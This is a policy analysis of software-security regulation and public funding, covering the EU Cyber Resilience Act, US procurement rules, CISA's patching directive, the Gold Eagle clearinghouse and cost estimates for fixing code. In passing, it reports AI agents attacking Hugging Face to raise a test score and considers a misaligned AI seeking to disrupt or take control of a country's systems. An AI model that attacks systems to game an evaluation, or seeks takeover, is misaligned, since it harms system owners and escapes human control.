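The reporting system started on time, and *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it was running by 14 September. Daniel Thompson called the new duty "not too bad" on an open-source security podcast, but said many more requirements were coming (Bressers, 2026, *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*). His judgement fits the first stage, which requires vendors to send information and leaves the expensive engineering until later.

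No figures from the first months of reporting seem to be public. ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends in the notifications, and the Commission has until the same month to assess how well the platform works. Neither report would directly show whether products had become safer. A rise in notifications could mean more attacks or just better compliance.

Many people who make software know little about the Act. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 843 people. According to CyberMaterial, 66% of the manufacturers and developers surveyed were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, rising to 72% in the United States and Canada. CyberMaterial also reports that 41% of organisations had not worked out whether the Act applied to them. *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026) puts the comparable level of unfamiliarity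 in 2025 at 62%. With samples of this size, the increase could easily be chance, but a year of publicity did not improve awareness much.

These percentages do not measure how many vendors will break the law. A volunteer who earns nothing from their code has little need to study the Act, and a programmer at a large company may leave it to the legal department. The 41% is more worrying, because a company that does not know whether the Act covers it is unlikely to have budgeted for compliance.

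The European Commission published its guidance late, on 27 July 2026, less than seven weeks before reporting began. The guidance has 67 practical examples, and the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists open-source software, support periods and the meaning of a substantial modification among the topics covered. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that authorities and outside assessors are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

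Technical standards may cause a longer delay. The Act sets goals, and standards turn them into detailed tests. A vendor that follows an approved standard can presume that its product complies with the requirements the standard covers. In 2025 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for 41 standards, with deadlines starting in August 2026. The last group is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main rules apply, and the Commission still has to assess each standard before vendors can rely on it to presume compliance.

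Late standards would most affect class I products, such as routers, browsers and operating systems. Without an approved standard or certification scheme, manufacturers must have an outside body assess these products instead of doing it themselves. EU countries are supposed to try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026. If there are too few, compliant products could be held up waiting for assessment while older units, which the Act does not require anyone to repair, stay in use.

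### The case against the Act

Some of the fiercest criticism concerned open source. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned that the draft law could burden people who give software away. The final text exempts unpaid volunteers and protects open-source stewards from fines, which resolves much of this criticism. A small company that makes money from its open-source software still has most of a vendor's duties. This is reasonable from a customer's point of view, but it may discourage some developers from charging.

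In an open letter in October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to the 24-hour reporting rule, warning that governments would receive details of flaws that nobody had yet patched and might misuse them or lose them to hackers. The final law asks for only basic information in the first 24 hours, allows authorities to delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, and requires strict handling of unpatched flaws. These protections reduce the danger, but a central collection of exploited flaws remains a valuable target for human and AI attackers.

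Manufacturers including Siemens and Ericsson warned in November 2023 that outside assessments could create bottlenecks and disrupt supplies. Legislators eased this problem by shortening the list of products that need strict assessment and dropping industrial control systems from it. As a result, manufacturers can assess their own products even when those products include some of the equipment that would be most dangerous if attacked.

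Paperwork is a more general complaint. A vendor has to document its risk assessment, design, tests and repair procedures, then keep the file for at least ten years. This work can take engineers away from fixing flaws. The Act lets small firms use a simplified form and requires lower assessment fees for them. Authorities also need some record to inspect, since they cannot tell how a product was developed from the finished device. Whether the paperwork is worthwhile depends largely on whether authorities use it to find insecure products.

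The newest difficulty is that legislators wrote the Act when finding a flaw was expensive. The Act bans shipping products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vendor can manage five of these before a release, but if an AI scan finds 200, it may have to postpone the release for months. The delay could improve security, but it also keeps customers on the old version, whose flaws may be worse. The Act's defenders can reply that the ban covers only exploitable flaws and that the Act sets goals without prescribing technology, so authorities can adapt it as tools improve.

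### Whether the Act rewards AI scanning

The Act's security requirements do not mention AI scanning. The closest requirement is to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews". As AI scans become cheap and routine, an authority could argue that testing without one is no longer effective. A vendor could answer that it used established methods and followed the relevant standard. Until a standard, official guidance or a court ruling settles the question, a vendor cannot be sure whether it has to scan.

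The ban on known flaws gives some vendors a reason not to look for them. A scan before release can turn an unknown flaw into one that the vendor must fix, which is the tax on looking that Sistany describes. The Act does not define "known", so it is unclear how much a vendor could gain by skipping a scan that all its competitors run. Vendors must record the flaws they become aware of and keep their test reports for inspectors. But they write these records themselves, and a narrow scan may produce a cleaner file than a thorough one.

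Two features of the Act reduce the disincentive to look for flaws. Vendors do not have to report flaws they find through good-faith testing, so a scan does not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. They also remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout the support period, so a flaw missed before release may need a more urgent repair later.

AI may also widen the Act's duty to repair without any change to its text. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". Some flaws were impractical to exploit when an attack took an expert weeks. If AI can now build the same attack in an hour, those flaws may meet this definition, and vendors that set them aside in earlier risk assessments would have to reassess them.

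The definition of an exploited flaw is harder to apply to AI attackers. Vendors must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get a better test score, and no person had told them to. An authority would probably expect a vendor to report such an attack, because the vendor's customers face the same danger whatever the agents' goal. But the Act does not define "malicious actor", so a vendor that did not want to report could argue that a misdirected AI is not one.

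## Procurement rules and direct public funding

A government can also use its own money to get software hardened. It can require security in the products it buys, or it can pay for work that no vendor or operator would otherwise do. The United States has tried both. Procurement rules influence companies that want the government's business, while public funding can also reach a volunteer maintainer or a poor water utility that sells the government nothing.

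### A signed promise of secure development

In 2020 Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update of Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including several US government agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that used federal purchasing power to demand safer software.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes what followed. NIST, the government's standards institute, published a framework of secure development practices. In 2022 and 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, told agencies to obtain from each software vendor a signed attestation that it followed NIST's guidance. CISA wrote a common form, published in March 2024,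 and set up a central repository for the completed forms. Vendors had to confirm, among other things, that they protected the computers on which they built their software and checked their code for vulnerabilities.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a memorandum by its director (Vought, 2026), rescinded the earlier instructions and called the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still choose to use the form and to write contracts that require a vendor to supply an SBOM on request. Each agency must keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and set its own security policy for them.

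The form was probably not much of a burden for large vendors. Steve Lipner, executive director of the software security industry association SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode did not find the attestation especially burdensome and mainly objected that it covered only part of NIST's framework. A small vendor with no security programme would have found it harder. The criticism that the form was "unproven" is fairer. It had existed for less than two years, and nobody seems to have compared the products of vendors that signed with those of vendors that didn't. The form also covered how vendors worked, and a vendor can follow every listed practice and still ship a serious flaw.

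### Suing over false promises

A false attestation can also expose a vendor to a lawsuit. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows of the deception can bring the case and usually keeps 15–30% of the money recovered. This helps when buyers can't easily see how secure a product is, because it rewards the people most likely to know what the vendor is concealing.

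Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it kept selling surveillance-camera software to governments for years after learning of serious flaws in it. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software and misrepresented their security. The Justice Department maintained that a seller's claims to the government could be false whether or not anyone had broken in. The government therefore avoids much of the difficulty an injured hospital patient faces in proving that a particular flaw caused the harm.

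But these sums are small for large companies. Illumina's settlement was about 0.2% of its annual revenue. The law also requires a false claim, and a vendor has fewer chances to make one if its contract has no security terms. When OMB made the form optional, it removed a statement that later lawsuits could have challenged as false.

The Pentagon has a stricter scheme for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It covers how a company protects government information on its own network, so it makes contractors' own systems more secure but does little for the products they sell. At the middle level, a company must meet 110 requirements. From November 2026, many companies would have needed an outside assessor to confirm this, instead of assessing themselves as before.

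The Pentagon suspended that phase before it began. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, quotes a memo attributing the suspension to "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on suppliers, especially small ones. The Pentagon had estimated in 2024 that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $100,000 every three years. For a company with $500,000 a year in defence sales, that is nearly 7% of those sales, not including the cost of fixing any security problems. Some of these companies would have stopped selling to the Pentagon, so the assessment would not have improved their security.

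### How much of the market federal buyers can move

US federal agencies spend a little over $100 billion a year on information technology, including staff, equipment and the upkeep of old systems. Worldwide software sales are above $1.2 trillion. Even if agencies spent their whole IT budget on software, they would make up only about 8% of the market. If they spend a quarter of it on software, which is a guess, their share is about 2%.

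Federal buyers can have more influence than these percentages suggest, because a vendor usually writes its code once and sells it to everyone. Suppose a vendor has $200 million in annual sales, 5% of them to federal agencies, and earns $8 million on those federal sales after direct costs. If every agency insists on a security programme that costs $2 million a year, the vendor is better off paying for it than losing the sales. Its other customers, who account for 95% of its sales, then also get a safer product, even though they didn't ask for it.

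The result changes if each agency sets its own terms. Suppose the strictest agency accounts for only $1 million of the $8 million. The vendor would rather lose that customer than spend $2 million to keep it. OMB's memorandum sensibly lets agencies ask for more where the danger is greater, but an agency acting alone has much less bargaining power.

Some of the benefit of federal purchasing rules can stay inside the government. Large cloud companies run separate versions of their services for public agencies, and extra protection in those versions may not reach a hospital that buys the ordinary one. Federal purchasing has the least influence over suppliers that sell little to federal agencies, such as a company whose pump controllers go mostly to town water utilities. It also doesn't give volunteer maintainers, who sell nothing, more time to review patches.

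### Three days for the worst flaws

Agencies run software as well as buying it, and the government can order its own agencies to install patches. On 10 June 2026 CISA did this with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which applies to civilian federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts flaws by four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV)?
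- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw with a public identification number, so each agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. The fixed deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A CISA official quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, said a flaw with three or more of the dangerous attributes must be patched within three days. In the most serious cases, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before the patch arrived.

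If a flaw lets an automated attack take total control of a server that runs a public website, an agency has three days to fix it under the official's rule, even if nobody has reported an attack. The same flaw on an internal server that outsiders cannot reach has only two of the attributes, so the agency has longer. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the three-day deadline applies to the internal server too. Agencies can also change the deadline themselves, for instance by taking a system off the internet.

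The least urgent flaws fall into a tier called "fix on system upgrade", which means they can wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that at one large agency 1% of flaws fell into the three-day tier and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Letting those flaws wait is a sensible use of limited time against most attackers. But an old system with no upgrade planned could keep its flaws for years, and an intruder who got in through another machine could use them to go further.

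The three-day deadline also helps only once a fix is available. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or other protective measure already exists. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, cites the security company Mandiant's finding that patches arrive on average seven days after attackers can exploit a flaw. An agency that met every deadline would still be exposed during that week, unless it could disconnect the system.

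Some evidence suggests that deadlines make agencies fix flaws faster. An earlier directive, issued in November 2021, created the KEV catalogue and set deadlines for fixing the flaws in it. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. In 2023 CISA said that agencies fixed catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. Part of that difference would have appeared without deadlines, since people hurry to fix flaws that attackers are using.

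Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, avoided this problem in a 2024 study by comparing how organisations handled the same catalogued flaws. It found that federal civilian agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, so the directive may not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests that a deadline can work without fines if somebody checks progress.

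### Quick to write and quick to cancel

Directive 26-04 does not bind contractors directly, but it requires agencies to review their contracts and decide what to change. The first changes came quickly. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, published a notice about its own new rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities. The rules become mandatory by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive (FedRAMP, 2026). By comparison, most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027, more than five years after the European Commission proposed it in September 2022.

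A government can introduce a contract term quickly because doing so requires no new statute. The term binds only companies that sell to the government, since vendors accept it in exchange for the sale. It is also easy to withdraw: one memorandum ended compulsory attestation 22 months after CISA published the form, and another stopped the Pentagon's outside assessments before they started.

Attestation might have lasted longer under a plan to write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, because changing that rulebook usually requires public notice and comment. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already dropped the plan. Sudden reversals affect even vendors that would have complied, because hiring a security team and rebuilding old code take years, and a vendor has less reason to begin if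 it expects the requirement to disappear.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The federal government's main new effort to help others fix their software began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to set up a vulnerability clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July.

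Gold Eagle mainly sorts reports and passes them on:

1. A company or researcher submits a report through VINCE, an online platform run by the organisation at Carnegie Mellon University that includes CERT/CC.
2. Gold Eagle's software uses AI to remove duplicates, check whether the flaw is real and rank it.
3. CERT/CC's analysts may then work with the vendor or maintainer on a fix and on when to publish the flaw.
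4. Operators receive advice about which patches to install first.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another alert from Wiley, says the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon jointly manage the clearinghouse. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official who said a team of government and industry engineers would also help fix flaws. Gold Eagle cannot order a vendor to write a patch or an operator to install one.

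It also has no announced budget. The White House (2026) says it uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the executive order names no sum. The order did direct OMB to look for grant programmes with money available, but only for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Such grants would do little for the people who have to review and install patches.

Sorting reports can still save maintainers time. If eight companies find the same flaw in the same library, and each report takes half an hour to read, merging them saves the maintainer three and a half hours. That is a substantial gain for someone with ten spare hours a week, but it depends on the companies sending their reports to Gold Eagle first. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world would keep reporting directly to maintainers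 whatever the clearinghouse did.

Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. Gold Eagle would then partly move the queue from maintainers to CERT/CC. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar criticism that better coordination does not create the engineers needed to put fixes in place. Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws also carries the same risk of theft as the EU's reporting platform.

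Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in because "the private sector is doing a great job". Private groups have started several clearinghouses, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Athena at the security company Chainguard. But Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 showed that maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the government can help by telling operators about vulnerabilities and what they can do about them. Government intelligence agencies may know which industries hackers plan to attack, information that a private clearinghouse could not easily get.

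Companies' willingness to share information about threats may depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits when they do. An official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives approved an extension only to 11 December. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about what protection companies would get for reporting flaws. Until these protections are settled, a company with an unpatched flaw has good reason to delay reporting it.

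The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. There appears to be no public count of the reports it has handled or the patches that resulted. Moussouris had advised the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

### Fewer people at the agency in charge

CISA has to do much of this work with fewer staff. Its workforce fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year. The administration also proposed cutting its budget for the 2026 financial year by $495 million, to about $2.4 billion. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding an information-sharing centre that had given local governments free warnings and monitoring. Stamos argues that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with infrastructure operators, because Congress gave CISA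 the job that the Treasury now leads.

AI may let fewer people process more reports, but it is less likely to replace an adviser who visits a water plant and helps its staff decide what they can safely disconnect.

The executive order does mention the operators that need this kind of help. It directed CISA to make security tools and services, including powerful AI models "where appropriate", easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A scanning tool would help a hospital that doesn't know where its weaknesses are, but it would do much less for the water utility in the earlier example, which knows its control system is unsafe and is $150,000 short of the price of a new one. In August 2026, California announced its own programme to help find flaws, harden networks and respond to attacks, covering critical infrastructure as well as state systems.

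### Grants for towns and hospitals

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the main federal source of money for hardening local government. Congress created it in 2021 with $1 billion to spend over four years. In 2025, the last of those years, it offered about $92 million. Split evenly among the country's 90,000 or so local governments, that would be roughly $1,000 each. States can concentrate the money where they think it will do most good, and $92 million would cover a $150,000 shortfall at about 600 utilities. But a utility cannot plan a long project around a programme that may stop. Morris reports in *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal* that the programme had already expired when Congress revived it until 30 September 2026.

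In 2024 the Biden administration proposed $800 million to help about 2,000 poorly funded hospitals adopt basic cybersecurity protections, or about $400,000 each, but Congress did not provide the money. States may now use part of a $50 billion federal programme for rural health care, which runs from 2026 to 2030, to improve hospitals' cybersecurity. The same money can also pay for staff, equipment and new services, so a state could reasonably choose to keep a clinic open rather than make a records system safer.

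### Letting utilities charge their customers

Power companies can also recover security spending through higher bills if their regulators allow it. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission charges and wholesale electricity sales between states, created an incentive for voluntary security work. A utility can spread an approved cost over up to five years and earn a return on the part its customers have not yet repaid.

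Suppose a utility spends $1 million on better monitoring, recovers $200,000 a year from its customers and earns 10% on the remaining balance. Over five years, its customers repay the $1 million plus $300,000 in returns, or $1.30 each if there are a million of them. The utility profits from the investment even if most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people, so cost recovery can correct underinvestment without making the utility liable for that harm.

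The incentive can also reward waste, because the utility earns more when it spends more. The regulator must therefore judge whether each project is worth its cost, which is difficult when neither it nor the utility can easily measure security. The incentive covers only work that goes beyond existing rules. It does not cover local distribution networks, whose prices state regulators usually control, and most town-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives set their own prices.

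Water utilities cannot use the power regulator's incentive, but many can pay for security improvements with low-interest loans from funds that states run with federal support. If the hypothetical water utility borrowed the $150,000 it lacks at 3% over ten years, it would repay about $17,600 a year, or about $6 for each of its 3,000 households. The loan would let it pay for the new control system, if it could find a contractor to install it.

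## Whether the money and the rules could arrive at the needed scale and pace

The last premise of the underinvestment argument is that law and public money will not solve the problem for enough operators, vendors and maintainers in time, even though a cheap loan can solve it for one water utility. Whether this premise is true depends on what the work costs and when the rules take effect.

### What it costs to find and fix a flaw

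DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real open-source software, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. All 11 patches were for Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Of the 18, six were in C, an older language common in infrastructure software, and the systems patched none of those.

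DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but tasks included demonstrating flaws and assessing bug reports as well as writing patches, and the teams often duplicated one another's work. Together they spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct patches, though one team working alone would have avoided the duplication.

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the full sum, it spent about $17,000 per flaw. Part of that rewarded the teams rather than covering their expenses, but they now had to work with the software's maintainers, which the contest had not required.

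Finding flaws has since become much cheaper. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security firm Forescout used Claude models to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices, including industrial and medical equipment, communicate over a network. Forescout confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, and spent $1,200–2,300 on the models and about 80 hours on checking. If the checking cost $100–250 an hour, the search cost roughly $90–225 per flaw, excluding the work of building the tool. Forescout estimated that the same job would have taken nine months by hand, according to *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026).

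### Rewriting code instead of patching it

Many of the worst flaws in C and C++ programs are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The newer language Rust prevents most of these errors, so translating old code into Rust can remove them without anyone having to find each one. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes spending $100 million to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code with AI before 2030.

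Two recent projects suggest that the translation itself could cost less than that. One produced an AI-written copy of curl, the file-transfer program. In the other, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved it to Rust from Zig, another language that allows memory errors. Gergely gives the price of the Bun rewrite in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

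| Project | Lines translated | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of curl | 185,000 | $8,600 | 5 cents |
| Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | 31 cents |
| The Great Refactor (proposed) | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |

The Bun figure covers only AI use, while IFP's budget is mostly for expert staff. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, and Gergely quotes his estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used.

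Bun was a favourable case because Sumner knew the code very well and his team already had a test suite with a million checks that worked on both the old and new versions. IFP wants to start with libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to show whether a translation works. Such libraries may be rare, because the tests of a neglected library are likely to be neglected too. Google's security team used AI to translate an image library called giflib and still needed people to oversee the work, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

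In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen describes a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal of replacing a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. At that rate, 83 engineers could finish in about a year. Van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise such large systems in months.

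Curl's lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), objects to rewriting on other grounds. He says in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that writing code once was never the hard part. The project fixed about 200 bugs during the roughly three weeks that AI agents spent copying curl, and the copy has none of those fixes. Only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026 were memory errors that Rust would probably have prevented.

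His figures could lower IFP's estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. IFP assumes that an attack costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that fixing one costs $3,000, which makes preventing a memory error worth $27,000. It also assumes that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. If the share were 17%, as in curl, the saving would fall to about $490 million. That still exceeds the $100 million budget, but it may not also cover the cost of maintaining the new code. Curl is unusually well tested, so a neglected library might have a larger share of memory errors.

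### A five-year budget

No published estimate seems to cover the whole job, but we can make a rough one from the prices above for five years and three kinds of work.

1. **Fixing reported open-source flaws.** Suppose there are 200,000 of them. Anthropic's models alone had suspected nearly 38,000 by November, and monthly disclosures of flaws in all kinds of software doubled in 2026, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. IFP's $3,000 for a fix, plus the costs of finding and checking a flaw given by Pesoli and colleagues, comes to between $3,700 and $6,400. At $5,000 each, the total is $1 billion.

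2. **Rewriting the riskiest shared code.** Translating 100 million lines costs $100 million on IFP's budget. Suppose those lines belong to 1,000 libraries and each new version needs half an engineer, at $100,000 a year. Five years of upkeep adds $500 million.

3. **Installing fixes and replacing equipment at operators.** The United States has roughly 60,000 water systems, hospitals and power companies. Suppose a third of them need a $250,000 replacement like the one in the water utility example, and every ten share a security engineer who costs $150,000 a year. That comes to $9.5 billion. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives a crude world total of $38 billion.

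| Work | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported flaws | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Rewriting shared code | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | $6 billion |
| Work at operators | $8 billion | $38 billion | $330 billion |

The low case assumes 40,000 reported flaws at $3,000 each, and the high case assumes a million at $5,000 each. For rewriting, the low case assumes that existing maintainers adopt the new code at no extra cost, and the high case covers ten times as much code. In the low case, a tenth of operators replace equipment at $100,000 each and spend $5,000 a year each on support. In the high case, all operators replace equipment at $1 million each and spend $75,000 a year each on support.

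Work at operators makes up 96% of the central estimate, and its low figure is larger than the high figure for either of the other jobs. The result depends most on how much equipment needs replacing. If operators could secure the same systems by disconnecting them from the internet, at $5,000 each, their central figure would fall from $38 billion to about $18 billion. AI could also reduce the cost of support. Schneier suggests it could test patches on a simulated copy of an operator's systems, which would remove one of the main reasons for delay.

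The central total of about $40 billion is $8 billion a year. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, so the central budget would add about 3%. Even the high estimate would add less than 30%. The world can evidently afford the central budget, but most existing security spending comes from organisations protecting themselves, and little of it reaches small utilities.

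Public money for the largest job is far below what the estimate implies. The American share is $1.9 billion a year, about 20 times what the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program offered in 2025. Funding for code is much closer to the estimated need. Technology companies' grants to open source are already in the tens of millions of dollars, and a few large companies could pay for the whole rewriting project. There is also some public research money, including $5 million that DARPA gave four universities to work on translating C into Rust (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

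Even with the money, hiring enough engineers would take time. Providing one engineer for every ten American operators would require 6,000 engineers, six times the number of contractors Bank of America hired for its own repairs and other work.

### Legal dates and the spread of hacking ability

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer can't monitor those copies or switch them off. The time lag between the leading private models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough estimate of how soon developers lose control of strong hacking ability.

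That gap seems to be months. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%, so more than four-fifths of the improvement remained. One test score does not show that K3.1 Pro can do everything Mythos can, but it suggests that strong hacking ability is no longer confined to a few American companies.

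APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an experiment that suggests the same. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, reached the same finding as Claude Sonnet when searching for a flaw, at a similar cost. But GLM 5.1 ran on Z.AI's own computers, and a smaller model the researcher tried failed, so for now the hardware required still keeps some people from running a capable model themselves. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that rediscovering a known flaw is much easier than finding a new one, because someone has already narrowed the search.

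| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Selected organisations get access to Mythos |
| June 2026 | CISA sets new patching deadlines for federal agencies |
| September 2026 | Vendors must report exploited flaws in the EU |
| November 2026 | Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| December 2026 | The EU's new product liability rules begin, for newly marketed products |
| December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin, for products sold from then on |

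If open-weight models stay seven months to a year behind the leading models, the equivalent of today's leading models will become available for anyone to download sometime between July and December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties will only just be starting then, and they will take years to reach most equipment because they apply to new units. If industrial controllers last 15 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, the Act will cover only about 7% of them by December 2028 and will not cover half until mid-2035. For devices that last three years, it would cover half by mid-2029.

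CISA's directive took effect much sooner, but only for civilian federal agencies. No rule yet applies as broadly as the Act and takes effect as quickly as the directive. Operators of old equipment outside government get little help from either.

The spread of open-weight models is a better guide to when criminals will get these abilities than to when a misaligned AI could use them. Such an AI might first appear inside a leading company, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did, with abilities that no downloadable model yet has. Defenders would then have less time than the table suggests. But open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when the commercial models refused to examine the attack.

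### How much hardening is enough

Most security rules are designed for ordinary threats. The Cyber Resilience Act requires vendors to provide security suited to a product's risks, and CISA's deadlines depend partly on which flaws attackers already use. This is a sensible way to reduce losses from criminals, but an AI that wanted to disrupt a country or take control of its systems would have no reason to spare unprofitable targets and might need to enter only a few important ones.

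The Gordon–Loeb example shows how much this changes the target. The table adds AI tools and a stronger attacker to the earlier case of 10,000 organisations.

| Organisations the attacker can enter | Spending by each organisation |
|---|---|
| 447, if each considers only its own losses | $214,000 |
| 224, the best level for society against ordinary losses | $437,000 |
| 100 | $990,000 |
| 10 | $10 million |

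Liability or a subsidy that fully corrected the externality would move these organisations from the first row to the second. That would not be enough to stop an attacker who needed 100 of them. In this model, each halving of the number of soft targets costs about twice as much as the one before, so reducing the number enough to stop an attacker who needs only ten would be extremely expensive. The model assumes that some risk always remains and that every organisation is equally useful to the attacker. A government could do better by concentrating its money on the few systems that matter most, if it could identify them.

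Fixing every flaw also takes much longer than fixing most of them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses defenders who keep finding and repairing weaknesses. The paper studies attacks on AI systems, but the arithmetic applies to any fixed list of flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each has a 5% chance of being found and fixed in any given week. After a year, about 70 remain, and it takes more than four years to be 99% sure that none do. If developers keep adding new flaws, the program may never be free of flaws at any one moment, even though someone eventually fixes each one.

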